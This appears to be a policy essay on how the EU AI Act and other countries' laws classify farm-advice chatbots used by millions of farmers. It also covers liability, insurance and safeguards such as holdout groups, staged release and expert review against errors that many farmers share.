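The EU's AI Act of 2024 assigns most duties according to what a system is for. AI that an employer uses to choose between ten job applicants will have to meet some of the strictest duties in European AI law from December 2027, while a chatbot that tells ten million farmers when to sow and what to spray will probably only have to make clear that it is a machine. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, delaying its high-risk rules and narrowing one of its main definitions.

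Ten million farmers is more than the number of farms in the EU, which was about 9.1 million in 2020. The EU AI Act does not cover an Indian chatbot that advises only Indian farmers, but applying it to one is still useful because other governments borrow from EU law. *The EU AI Act and the Food System* (Val, 2025) notes that the Act also binds foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU, so it can influence products made elsewhere. The paper adds that the EU's data protection law has a similar global reach on paper, but critics doubt it is enforced well enough for that reach to have much effect.

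### Classifying the chatbot step by step

The Act first bans certain uses, including systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerability in ways that cause significant harm. Giving a wrong sowing date by mistake is not manipulation, but a chatbot might be manipulative if a pesticide company secretly paid for it to recommend extra sprays, particularly if it targeted farmers because they were poor.

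An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws require an outside body to assess. Since July 2026, a safety component has meant a part intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or one whose failure endangers them. The European Parliament and Council also excluded systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

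Pesticide advice could meet that last test, because a farmer who mixes ten times the right dose on a chatbot's advice could be poisoned. A wrong sowing date endangers only the crop, and the 2026 rule on dangerous failures mentions health and safety but not property. In both cases, the chatbot would also have to be part of a listed product. Advice on a phone is not part of a sprayer or a tractor, and EU pesticide law is not on the list of product laws.

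The answer could change if the chatbot sent the dose straight to a sprayer. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) confirms that AI supplied as an add-on or a remote service can be high-risk if it meets all the conditions. But under the 2026 amendments, the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028. Before these changes, Val concluded that the Act mattered most in agriculture for farm vehicles and machinery. A robot sprayer may therefore face stricter rules than a chatbot's advice, even if the advice reaches far more farms.

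The third step is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections. Farm advice is not on the list. The entry for critical infrastructure covers digital networks, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity but not food, although a separate EU law on protecting critical services includes large-scale food production and wholesale distribution. AI that operates the gates of a public irrigation network might count as part of the water supply, but a chatbot that tells a farmer when to irrigate almost certainly would not.

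The essential-services entry is the most likely to apply to a farm chatbot that does more than advise. It covers AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, and AI that scores people's creditworthiness. It might cover a chatbot that decides which farmers receive a seed subsidy, but it does not cover one that only explains the subsidy. A lender's software is high-risk if it scores one farmer for a loan, but the entry does not cover advice on when to sow, even though a wrong date could leave a whole district unable to repay.

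According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines classify systems under Annex III solely by their intended purpose, so a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person, such as the farmer, makes the final decision. By the same logic, a system does not become high-risk just because it has ten million users.

The transparency rules do apply. People must know that they are dealing with AI, and developers must mark AI-generated text and speech so that software can detect it. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, these rules have applied since 2 August 2026 despite delays to other parts of the Act, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the markings. The rules would have done little to help Mr Wu, whose chatbot already carried a warning. The Act also requires organisations to support their staff's understanding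 of AI, and those staff would include extension workers who use a chatbot, but the amendments make clear that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

| Step | Does it cover the chatbot? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | No, unless it manipulates or exploits farmers | February 2025 |
| Safety components of products | No, if it only gives advice | August 2028 |
| Annex III uses | Probably not, unless it decides on benefits or credit | December 2027 |
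| Transparency | Yes | August 2026 |

Some doubt remains because the Commission has not finished its guidance. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, two months before the definition of a safety component changed, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* still lists them as a draft. The legal newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, reports that the draft gives yield forecasting in agriculture as an example of AI that is not a safety component. Sowing advice is similar to yield forecasting, but pesticide advice is less so because a wrong answer can injure someone.

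The classification also determines whether anyone has to report a failure. The European Commission's *Article 3* includes serious harm to property or the environment in its definition of a "serious incident". A wrong recommendation that killed the crops on 20,000 farms would qualify. But the duty to report falls on providers of high-risk systems, so a farm chatbot's developer could correct the error without telling any regulator.

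### Where the Act counts people

Under the Act, the Commission takes reach into account when it considers adding new high-risk uses. The criteria in *Article 7*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include how widely a system is used, whether it can harm many people at once, how much people depend on it, whether they are in a vulnerable position and how easily the harm can be reversed. Advice to poor farmers who have no other adviser would point towards high risk on nearly all of these, including reversibility, since a crop sown at the wrong time cannot be sown again that season.

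However, the Commission can use these criteria only for systems in one of the eight areas already in Annex III, and only if it finds that the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Agriculture is not one of the areas, so even a chatbot that every farmer in Europe relied on would fail the first condition. The Commission could argue that public farm advice belongs under essential services, because that area's title covers people's "enjoyment" of those services as well as their access to them. That would be a bold reading, since the Commission has so far read the list narrowly. Adding a new area would require a new law. The Act requires the Commission to report by August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether to propose one.

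Reach also matters in the rules on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and often serve as the base model for a chatbot. The most powerful models pose "systemic risk", so their developers must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* says that systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* adds that the thresholds could take into account how many users a model may affect.

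In practice capability comes first. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb for a language model is

training calculations ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens),

where a token is a word or part of a word. Llama 3.1 8B, the small Meta model in the betting experiment described earlier, has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to 7.2 × 10²³, about a fourteenth of the threshold. The figure would be the same whether the model advised ten farmers or ten million. Val doubts that computation is a good measure even of capability.

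The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. The seven criteria in Annex XIII, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of registered end-users and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The law presumes such an impact once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model. Farmers run businesses, so a popular farm model might easily reach that number. But this would meet only one criterion, and farmers in Bihar or Embu don't count toward it because they are not established in the EU.

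The definition of systemic risk is a further obstacle because it covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A small model that repeats a misprinted dose is dangerous because many people trust it, not because it is unusually capable. Lawyers could dispute whether the word "impact" in the designation rule overrides this definition, so a farm regulator would be unwise to rely on that reading.

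If the chatbot runs on one of the most powerful models, the model's developer does have these duties, but fulfilling them may not reveal the error. The EU's 2025 code of practice for such developers focuses on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. If the error comes from a faulty planting calendar in the chatbot operator's retrieval corpus, the model's developer may never see it.

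### Other laws that count users

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, comes much closer to the size-based rules for banks. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year these companies must assess the systemic risks their services create and pay for an independent audit. They must also reduce the risks they find and give approved researchers access to data.

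This law would not cover a farm chatbot with ten million users, because that is far below the threshold. The chatbot also answers each farmer privately from a fixed set of documents, so it is neither a search engine nor a "platform", which in this law means a service that spreads its users' posts to the public, such as a social network or online marketplace.

A threshold of a tenth of the population would give odd results in other countries. In Kenya it would be between five and six million people, so a service for the 7.2 million farmers on the national register would exceed it. In India it would be more than 140 million people, which is more than the number of land-owning farmers, so no farm service could reach it. The 38.8 million farmers who received monsoon forecasts are only about a quarter of that number. A share of the country's farmers would be a better measure than a share of its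 population, because neighbours, lenders and seed dealers have to absorb a widespread failure.

India already has a lower threshold for social media. Its 2021 rules for online intermediaries place extra duties on social networks with at least five million registered users in the country, such as appointing a compliance officer and reporting monthly on complaints. Farm advice services can have several times that many users, but the rules don't cover them because they advise users rather than connect them with each other.

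Under the amended AI Act, reach also helps to decide who enforces the rules for some AI systems, but it does not change their tier. The European Commission's AI Office now has sole charge of supervising AI systems built into very large platforms. It also supervises most systems whose developer made the underlying model.

### The countries where smallholders live

The countries with the most smallholders rely more on guidance than on binding AI law. In November 2025 India's IT ministry published voluntary AI governance guidelines that recommend against a separate AI law for now. One of their principles is to prefer innovation to restraint, other things being equal. The guidelines create no tier for farm advice and no duties that depend on the number of users.

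Kenya's national AI strategy, launched in March 2025, treats agriculture as a priority, mainly as a field where AI could do good. The strategy is a plan and does not bind developers. The country's 2019 Data Protection Act gives people some protection against fully automated decisions about them, but this probably does not cover a recommendation that a farmer is free to ignore.

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill with risk tiers in December 2024, but the lower house had not voted on it by the end of 2025. The bill as introduced in 2023 did not list farm advice as high-risk, but it told regulators to consider the number of people affected and the geographical extent of a system when adding new high-risk uses. That wording suits shared errors better than the EU's because it covers how far a mistake spreads as well as how many people it reaches.

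Vietnam has gone furthest. Its AI law, in force since March 2026, sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, using criteria that include the field of use, the range of users and the scale of a system's influence. A chatbot for millions of rice farmers could therefore, in principle, get a higher risk grade than the same chatbot for a few thousand. Whether it does depends on the government's list of high-risk systems. The law sets no number of users above which the grade must rise, so officials can consider how many farmers act on the advice but don't have to.

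China, where Wu lost his sesame, regulates public chatbots mainly for their effect on public opinion. Its 2023 rules require developers to register services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and to take effective steps to make answers more accurate and reliable. The registration process concentrates on forbidden content, and the rules don't require anyone to test a chatbot's knowledge of weedkillers, though a farmer could reasonably argue that a recipe that kills his crop breaks the accuracy rule.

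### Who may recommend a pesticide

Older laws on pesticides regulate advice more strictly than AI laws do. A 2009 EU directive requires member states to train and certify people who advise on pesticides professionally, including independent consultants, public advisers and sales agents. Shops that sell to professional users must have certified staff available to answer questions. California also licenses people who recommend pesticides for farm use.

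In Brazil, a farmer generally needs a prescription from a qualified professional, usually an agronomist, to buy a pesticide. A chatbot can suggest a product, but a licensed professional must still sign the prescription. That person is legally responsible if the prescription is wrong, and so has a reason to check the chatbot's suggestion. But if agronomists sign whatever the chatbot drafts, the requirement won't stop its errors from reaching farmers.

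India requires pesticide dealers to have a relevant degree or complete a training course, although the audit of Gujarat shops described earlier suggests this does not guarantee good advice. Kenya's pesticide law regulates the products and the premises that sell them more than it regulates advice. In both countries, a farmer who buys a product that a chatbot recommended from a licensed shop has followed the rules, even if nobody qualified has considered whether the product suits her crop.

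All these laws are designed for a human adviser with a limited number of clients. One incompetent agronomist might mislead a few hundred farmers before losing their licence. A chatbot can reach that many in an hour, and it is unclear who would hold its licence. A regulator could require a certified agronomist to approve the chatbot's pesticide answers in advance. This would apply an existing rule to the more dangerous part of the service without waiting for a change in AI law. It would not cover advice on sowing dates, which requires no licence in any country discussed here.

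### Who pays when the advice is wrong

Liability law might give developers a reason to be careful even if AI law does not. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Val explains that people harmed by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless. The Commission has withdrawn a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the AI had caused the harm.

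The new directive has a large gap for farmers. It covers injuries, so a farmer poisoned by a wrong dose could claim, but it excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, such as a commercial farmer's sesame crop. A family that eats part of what it grows might argue that its crop is not purely professional. If that argument succeeded, some of the EU's smallest farms would have better protection than larger ones.

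It is also uncertain whether wrong advice makes software defective. An Austrian newspaper told readers to treat pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction, but in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive still excludes mere information. A court could treat a chatbot's wrong dose as a fault in the software or as information that the software delivered, and the developer would be strictly liable only in the first case.

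In a case reported in January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim over false information a chatbot gave about a university. The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to show that the company was at fault, and it found that the company had given adequate warnings. A farmer in Wu's position would have a stronger claim of loss but would also have to show fault.

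Indian consumer law excludes free services. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that farmers who buy defective seed can claim as consumers. A farmer who loses a crop after following a free government chatbot's advice cannot. She would have to sue for negligence and prove what the chatbot told her, but a voice call may leave her with no record.

### The argument against grading by purpose alone

The case that risk tiers underrate mass advice depends on five premises, and they are not equally secure.

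1. The tier depends on a system's purpose and hardly at all on how many people use it. This is true of the EU's list of high-risk uses. It is only partly true of Vietnam's law.

2. People who use the same system share some of its errors. The evidence for this is strong for forecasts and for mistakes in source documents. It is weaker for chatbots, because few tests have asked the same question repeatedly.

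3. Enough people follow the advice for a shared error to matter. Here the answer varies enormously, from about 2% of farmers for the East African text messages to much of the country for Indonesia's subsidised rice programme.

4. Losses rise faster than the number of people harmed. There is good evidence for the direction, from Townsend's work on village insurance and Rosenzweig and Udry's on wages, but nobody has measured the size of the effect for bad farm advice.

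5. No other law makes up the difference. On the evidence above, pesticide law does so in part in Brazil, and liability law rarely does so anywhere.

If all five hold, two systems with the same purpose and the same error rate can belong in different tiers. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A regulator who assesses one farmer at a time will find the same probability and severity for a chatbot with a thousand users as for one with ten million. The regulator will see the difference only by considering how many farmers will be harmed together and how that affects each farmer's loss.

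The fourth premise, that losses are convex, strengthens the argument but is not essential to it. Even if losses only added up, a larger service would do more total harm when it failed, so it would be worth spending more to check it. If a safety assessment cost $1 million a year (an invented figure), it would come to $100 per farmer for a service with 10,000 users and 10 cents per farmer for one with ten million. A rule that exempts both services from the assessment or requires it of both ignores this difference.

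Different people defend different parts of this case. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argued in 2021 that AI regulation concentrates on harm to individuals and neglects harm to society. Haldane and May made a similar argument about banks, and Kleinberg and Raghavan about hiring algorithms. Val comes closest to making the case for agriculture. He lists a risk to food security among the sector's unresolved problems under the AI Act, but he does not propose a tier based on users.

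### How defenders of the tiers can answer

The EU's AI Act lets regulators add high-risk uses later. Adding farm advice would take longer, because agriculture would first have to become one of the listed areas. The 2026 amendments took only about eight months from proposal to adoption, but they mostly narrowed or delayed the high-risk rules. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* describes the Commission as having resisted pressure to read the high-risk class broadly. Systems already in use would also get a long grace period. Under the current dates, high-risk systems intended for public authorities that are already in service by December 2027 have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly before then.

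Others think liability is enough. Kosma Złotowski, a member of the European Parliament, argued in 2025 that the AI Liability Directive was premature and unnecessary, given the new product liability rules. His colleague Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed its withdrawal. For farm advice, Voss's position is more convincing, because the product liability rules leave out most commercial crops. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1984 that liability deters carelessness poorly when victims are unlikely to sue or when the person at fault cannot pay. Both are likely with farm advice. If 200,000 farmers each lost $100, few would go to court, and if they all did, the $20 million in damages could bankrupt the charity that ran the chatbot. The argument that liability is enough also carries little weight under the AI Act, because when the Commission considers adding a high-risk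 use, it must look at the redress that existing law provides, "with the exclusion of claims for damages".

A more serious objection is that heavy legal duties could leave farmers with worse advice. India's IT ministry takes this general view of AI regulation, and the European Parliament and Council cited compliance costs as a reason for the 2026 delays. The advice farmers get now is often poor, and a ministry that cannot afford an assessment may close its chatbot. Under the earlier illustrative loss formula, replacing poor, scattered advice with a single model cut the expected loss from about 2 million units a season to 1.1 million, so each season of delay adds about 0.9 million units of expected loss.

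The same formula shows when a delay is worthwhile. If the assessment halves the model's failure rate, it saves 0.55 million units every season, which makes up for one lost season in less than two. If it leaves the failure rate unchanged, the lost season is never made up. Most of the high-risk duties Val lists, such as risk management, well-managed data, record-keeping and human oversight, could reduce shared errors, but none requires a developer to measure how many users would be wrong at the same time. Simply moving farm advice into the existing high-risk tier might therefore cause much of the delay without finding the errors that justify it.

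The objection also weakens as a service grows. At 10 cents a farmer, the hypothetical assessment above would cost about a third of what the average recipient gained from the East African text messages in a season. For a small pilot, the same assessment would cost hundreds of times the benefit. This is a reason to exempt small services, and therefore to count users.

The last argument against using user counts is that they measure exposure, not harm. In 2023, Claudio Novelli and colleagues proposed a different way of assessing risk under the AI Act, which considers exposure alongside the hazard itself and people's vulnerability to it. A threshold based on registrations would count Kisan Sarathi, which has far more registered farmers than queries, as far larger than a chatbot with a million users who ask something every week. It would also treat a service that tells farmers the market price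 of onions the same as one that tells them how much insecticide to mix.

This is a good argument against setting the tier by number of users alone, but a weak one for ignoring that number. Size is only one of five categories in the bank score. A farm regulator could count active users separately for each kind of advice and set a lower threshold for advice on pesticide doses than for advice on prices. Active users are harder to count than registrations, and developers have little reason to count them unless a law requires it.

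## Ways to catch and contain a shared error

For decades, books on infant care told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, although babies who sleep that way are more likely to die suddenly. Many doctors and authors gave this advice, but they repeated each other's arguments and so made the same mistake. It lasted partly because none of them could see the damage it did, and farm advisers often can't see the damage their mistakes do either.

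### Why the advice on babies' sleep lasted

*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain from 1940 to 2002. One from 1943 recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts, as did many between 1954 and 1988. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended back sleeping in its 1955 edition and front sleeping in 1956. Spock later argued that babies on their backs were more likely to choke on vomit and might get flattened heads. Nobody had tested whether front sleeping was safer, though his argument sounded reasonable.

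Gilbert and colleagues also combined the studies that compared babies who had died suddenly with healthy ones. When they combined the two studies available by 1970, the odds of death were 2.9 times as high for babies on their fronts as for babies on their backs. The confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 7.47, but the result was already statistically significant. Nobody combined the two studies at the time, and although several teams had collected data on sleeping position, the next study on it wasn't published until 1986.

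Britain's "Back to Sleep" campaign began in November 1991. After similar campaigns in many countries, sudden infant deaths fell by 50–70%. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the old advice caused 11,000 deaths in England and Wales from 1974 to 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, Australasia and the rest of Europe. The first figure is crude because it assumes that, without that advice, the death rate in every earlier year would have been as low as it was just after the campaign.

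Individual doctors saw too few deaths to notice a pattern. Kinmonth's *Review of the epidemiology of sudden infant death syndrome*, published in a journal for family doctors in April 1990, gives a rate of 2.24 deaths per 1,000 births in England and Wales in 1987. At that rate, a family doctor with 30 new babies a year would see one such death about every 15 years. The review discusses front sleeping mainly as a possible cause of overheating, and notes that Sweden had few deaths although babies there slept on their fronts.

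While front sleeping was the standard advice, families whose babies were at low risk for other reasons were more likely to follow it, so comparing them with other families hid part of the harm. Gilbert and colleagues call this a "healthy adopter" effect. In studies from that period, the odds of death were 2.95 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts. In studies after the advice changed, they were 6.91 times as high.

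The same thing could happen with farm advice. Suppose 4% of careful farmers and 8% of others lose their crop in a normal season. If only the careful farmers follow a bad recommendation that raises their failure rate by half, 6% of them lose their crop. They still do better than the others, so a ministry that compared the two groups might conclude that the advice works.

### A randomly chosen group that gets the advice later

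An operator can avoid this mistake by choosing at random which farmers get the advice a season later. This holdout group has the same mixture of careful and careless farmers as the rest, and the same weather. If more crops fail among farmers with the advice, the advice is the likely cause.

The group has to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of farmers needed in each group is about

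16 × p̄(1 − p̄) / d²,

where p̄ is the average failure rate of the two groups and d is the difference between them. If bad advice raises crop failure from 5% to 7%, p̄ is 6% and d is 2 percentage points, so each group needs about 2,260 farmers.

Neighbours tend to fail together for other reasons, so 20 farmers from one village provide less information than 20 from different villages. If the operator assigns whole villages, the number must be multiplied by

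1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of farmers surveyed per village and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 20 farmers per village and a correlation of 0.1, this is 2.9, and each group needs about 6,500 farmers in some 330 villages.

In a service with ten million users, 6,500 farmers are fewer than one in a thousand. If the advice is worth 32 cents a season to each farmer, as the East African texts were, making this group wait costs its members about $2,100 in total. Surveying 13,000 farmers would cost far more. The delay would cost more if the advice were more valuable, as a good monsoon forecast probably is.

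A holdout group of this size can detect an error that affects the whole country, but not one confined to a small area. To detect the same rise in each of the 28 grid cells of the 2025 monsoon forecasts, the ministry would need to leave about 182,000 farmers without forecasts and survey twice that number. Harm is also harder to detect when few farmers follow the advice. If only 2% of farmers follow a message, nearly all of them must lose their crop to raise the failure rate from 5% to 7%. If half of those who follow it lose their crop, the rate rises to about 6%, and detecting that rise requires about 24,000 farmers in each group.

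Holdout groups are practical in a live service. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a medical chatbot trial that randomly divided 179 doctors into two groups. Patients of 62 doctors did not get the chatbot, while patients of the other 117 were randomly assigned to get it or not. Each of the three resulting patient groups made about 6,000 visits. Comparing the two patient groups without the chatbot can show whether it changed how doctors treated patients who did not get it.

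A farm service could do the same with districts and farmers. If farmers without the advice did worse in districts where others had it than in districts where nobody had it, the advice might be lowering crop prices or using up the local seed supply. The Odisha trial could not measure such effects because all its farmers were due to get the forecast texts.

### Staged release and the growing season

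Most crop failures become clear only at harvest, so a holdout group can stop a ministry from repeating a bad dose or planting calendar next year but cannot save this year's crop.

Staged release, in which a service starts with a small group and expands if nothing goes wrong, can sometimes limit harm within a season. Whether it does depends on how quickly the harm appears. Suppose that farmers act on the advice at a steady rate over W days, that the harm shows after D days, and that the operator needs R more days to notice and stop the advice. The share of farmers who have acted by then is

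(D + R) / W,

or all of them if this is above 1. In the table, the one-day delay for the weedkiller comes from Mr Wu's sesame, and the other numbers are invented.

| Wrong advice | Days until harm shows | Days to stop the advice | Days over which farmers act | Share who act before it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weedkiller mixture | 1 | 6 | 70 | 10% |
| Sowing date, followed by a dry spell | 20 | 6 | 20 | All |
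| Fertiliser dose | 120 | 6 | 30 | All |

Releasing weedkiller advice to a few hundred farmers a week early would prevent nearly all the damage from an error. Advice on sowing dates needs a whole season for each stage, because farmers who wait for the first group's results will miss the planting window. Even a successful season with a small group is weak evidence that a forecast is reliable, because it may fail only one year in a hundred.

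India's monsoon programme grew in stages, but its first stage did not test the accuracy of the AI models that produced the 2025 forecasts. PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* describes that stage, a 2024 pilot with 9.45 million farmers. Of these, 8.6 million got the Meteorological Department's forecast of total rainfall, and 850,000 in Telangana got a monsoon onset forecast from the Potsdam institute. The pilot tested the text-message system and whether farmers wanted forecasts. In phone surveys, 90% of farmers found the forecasts useful for planting decisions, which shows demand but would not reveal a rare error.

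An operator can shorten the delay by looking for early signs of trouble, such as farmers buying seed twice or asking why their seedlings are dying. Wu asked his chatbot what had gone wrong, so its operator probably had a record of the failure, whether or not anyone looked at it.

### Expert approval and declining to answer

Approval before release can catch an error before it causes harm. It is most useful for answers where a mistake could do serious damage and experts can check the facts, such as pesticide doses. In the Ghanaian system that Li and colleagues describe, extension officers who work in the farmer's area check new drafts.

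The main drawbacks are that checking takes officers' time and makes farmers wait. If a service gets 1,000 pesticide questions a day and reuses approved answers for 59.6% of them, as in the simulation, officers would have to check about 400 drafts a day. At ten minutes each, that would occupy eight or nine officers full time. A service with 100,000 questions a day would need more than 800 officers unless it could reuse more answers. In the simulation, the software had 95% of answers ready within 12.9 seconds, but a farmer whose question needs an officer's approval has to wait for the officer.

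A second approver helps only if they use different evidence from the first. If two agronomists each miss one error in ten, independently of each other, about one error in a hundred gets past both. But if both check a dose against the same misprinted manual, they will both approve the misprinted dose.

A service can also decline to answer when it is unsure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people made personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. The adviser withheld advice at random, so the advice was equally good in both groups. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice they received when the adviser sometimes withheld it, while people who didn't consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less.

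If farmers respond the same way, a service that declines some questions could make confident farmers more likely to follow its wrong answers. Less confident farmers might ignore good answers or ask a pesticide dealer instead. But farmers may respond differently because they eventually see how their crop turns out, while participants in the experiment never learned whether the advice was right.

A chatbot that declines to answer when its confidence is low can still pass on errors that don't lower its confidence. If it finds a misprinted dose in an official manual, it will probably give that dose with high confidence. Collis and colleagues warn that looking up documents "is not a full safety mechanism".

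### Local overrides and correction messages

The ministry could send each message to district offices a day or two before farmers receive it and let staff there block or change it. Local staff may catch mistakes that the ministry cannot see, such as a sowing date that is wrong for high ground.

Suppose a central message is wrong one time in a hundred, and a district office blocks half of the wrong messages but also 5% of the good ones. Out of 200 messages, it stops one bad one and about ten good ones on average. Letting the office block messages is worthwhile only if following a bad message harms farmers more than ten times as much as missing a good one. That is likely for a pesticide dose but less likely for a monsoon forecast. In 2025, an office that blocked the forecast would have left farmers with misleading news of early rain in the south.

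The ministry can also use overrides to detect errors. If 30 of 100 districts change the same message, the fault is probably in the message. But local independence can also let old mistakes persist. Finland revised its infant sleep guidelines in 2000, yet according to *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland*, its maternity clinics often still recommended side sleeping in the early 2000s.

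Once farmers have received a bad message, the operator can send a correction for less than a cent per farmer, but it only helps those who have not yet acted or can still undo what they did. Collis and colleagues say that retrieval provides a "paper trail", so a chatbot operator can find the answers that drew on a faulty document and phone only the farmers who received them.

A correction can be hard to get across even when it is simple and people have time to act on it. Ding, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants*, cite a finding that a fifth of American mothers put their babies to sleep in a position other than on their backs at some point in the first six months. Some probably know the advice but find that their babies sleep better that way. Public disagreement between experts can add to the difficulty. According to *Informal knowledge transfer in the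 period before formal health education programmes*, only 20 of the 249 articles on sudden infant death in *The Times* and *The Guardian* from 1985 to 1991 mentioned sleeping position, and some reported that experts disagreed.

Regular updates, like the weekly monsoon forecasts of 2025, avoid some of this confusion. Farmers who expect the odds to change may accept a new forecast more readily than an announcement that the last one was wrong.

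### Compensation and insurance

When prevention fails, a payment can let a farmer plant again. In Kenya, the insurance company ACRE Africa offers a Replanting Guarantee suited to a false start of the rains. It covers farmers free of charge for the first 21 days after planting, according to 3ie's *Formative evaluation on increasing the uptake of ACRE Hakika* (2020). A farmer finds a card in her seed packet and registers by phone. If weather data show that the rains have failed at her location during those days, she gets a payment automatically. The Global Inclusive Insurance Forum's *"The Insurance Works!" A story told by Jacinta Mutuse* describes a maize grower who received about 900 shillings ($9).

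Another ACRE product offers longer cover. The World Bank's *Disruptive innovations boost uptake of agriculture insurance solutions in Kenya* (2022) reports that farmers buy a scratch card for 50 shillings (50 cents) with their seed or fertiliser and can pay more for more cover.

When payouts depend on the weather, a farmer doesn't need to prove what a chatbot told her or that she followed it. The payouts also reach neighbours who made the same mistake without advice. But they don't cover a wrong pesticide dose, and the weather data may not match what happened on her field.

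Shared errors make insurance expensive. Suppose an insurer promises $9 each to a million farmers, and 1% need it in an average season. If the farmers' losses are independent, the insurer pays out about $90,000 every season. If all the farmers have losses together one season in a hundred, the average payout is the same, but the insurer must have $9 million ready at any time and will charge for doing so.

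Insurers are already worried about this problem in other industries. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance research body, notes that losses from generative AI are more correlated than traditional losses and can spread quickly among customers, and that uncertainty leads insurers to charge high premiums and offer low coverage limits. According to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, clauses that exclude AI are spreading through American liability policies. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that the insurer WR Berkley proposed excluding every claim that results from AI. Insurers also can't rely on customers choosing different AI companies. In *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, Rosanes (2026) reports research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen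 that found losses can spread even then.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from a single upstream failure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*. Paying each of the 38.8 million farmers in the 2025 monsoon programme $9 for replanting would cost about $350 million, which insurers could cover. If three in ten of those farmers lost a crop worth $200, replacing their income would cost about $2.3 billion. A government would probably have to pay most of that, and it could promise the money in advance so that farmers got it before the planting window closed.

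### Giving farmers different advice on purpose

A ministry could also limit the worst case by recommending different options to different farmers. This guarantees some variety, whereas several AI models may all recommend the same thing.

Suppose ten million farmers can plant either of two maize varieties. Each variety fails everywhere in one season out of a hundred, independently of the other, but the second yields slightly less in normal years. If everyone plants the higher-yielding variety, the expected loss under the illustrative formula given at the beginning is 1.1 million units a season. If half plant each, it falls to about 605,000 units. In about one season out of fifty, half the farmers lose their crop, but all of them lose it in only one season out of ten thousand.

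The five million farmers with the second variety get a lower yield every year in exchange for this protection. Dividing the farmers is worthwhile if each of them loses less than about 0.1 units from the lower yield, a tenth of what a farmer loses by failing almost alone. If the 10 in the loss formula were 1, the limit would be about 0.01 units. The case for varied advice therefore depends on how steeply losses rise as more farmers fail together.

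Varied advice is also hard to justify to the farmer who gets the inferior option. She asked what would be best for her farm, and a service that gives her its second choice without saying so misleads her. The service could instead describe both varieties and let farmers choose, though most might choose the same one. It could also suggest that each farmer plant some of both. Everyone would then lose half a crop when one variety failed, which is fairer than half the farmers losing everything, but a farmer with a very small plot may find planting both too much work.

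If the service cannot tell which option is better, these objections largely disappear. It can assign the options at random, tell farmers it is doing so, and compare the harvests to improve its advice for the next season.

### Whether one system is easier to correct

A single system makes most of these safeguards easier. It can keep a complete record of its answers, assign farmers to groups at random and replace a faulty document in minutes. Auditors had to visit shops in Gujarat to find out what 36 shopkeepers were recommending. A ministry with thousands of extension agents would need to retrain them all to change one dose, and some would keep giving the old one, as the Finnish clinics did.

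A large service can also pool evidence that an individual adviser, such as the doctor who saw one infant death in 15 years, would not have. At a failure rate of 5%, ten million farmers lose 500,000 crops a season. The service's record of its answers does not show these losses, so the operator has to ask a random sample of farmers about their harvests to find out about them.

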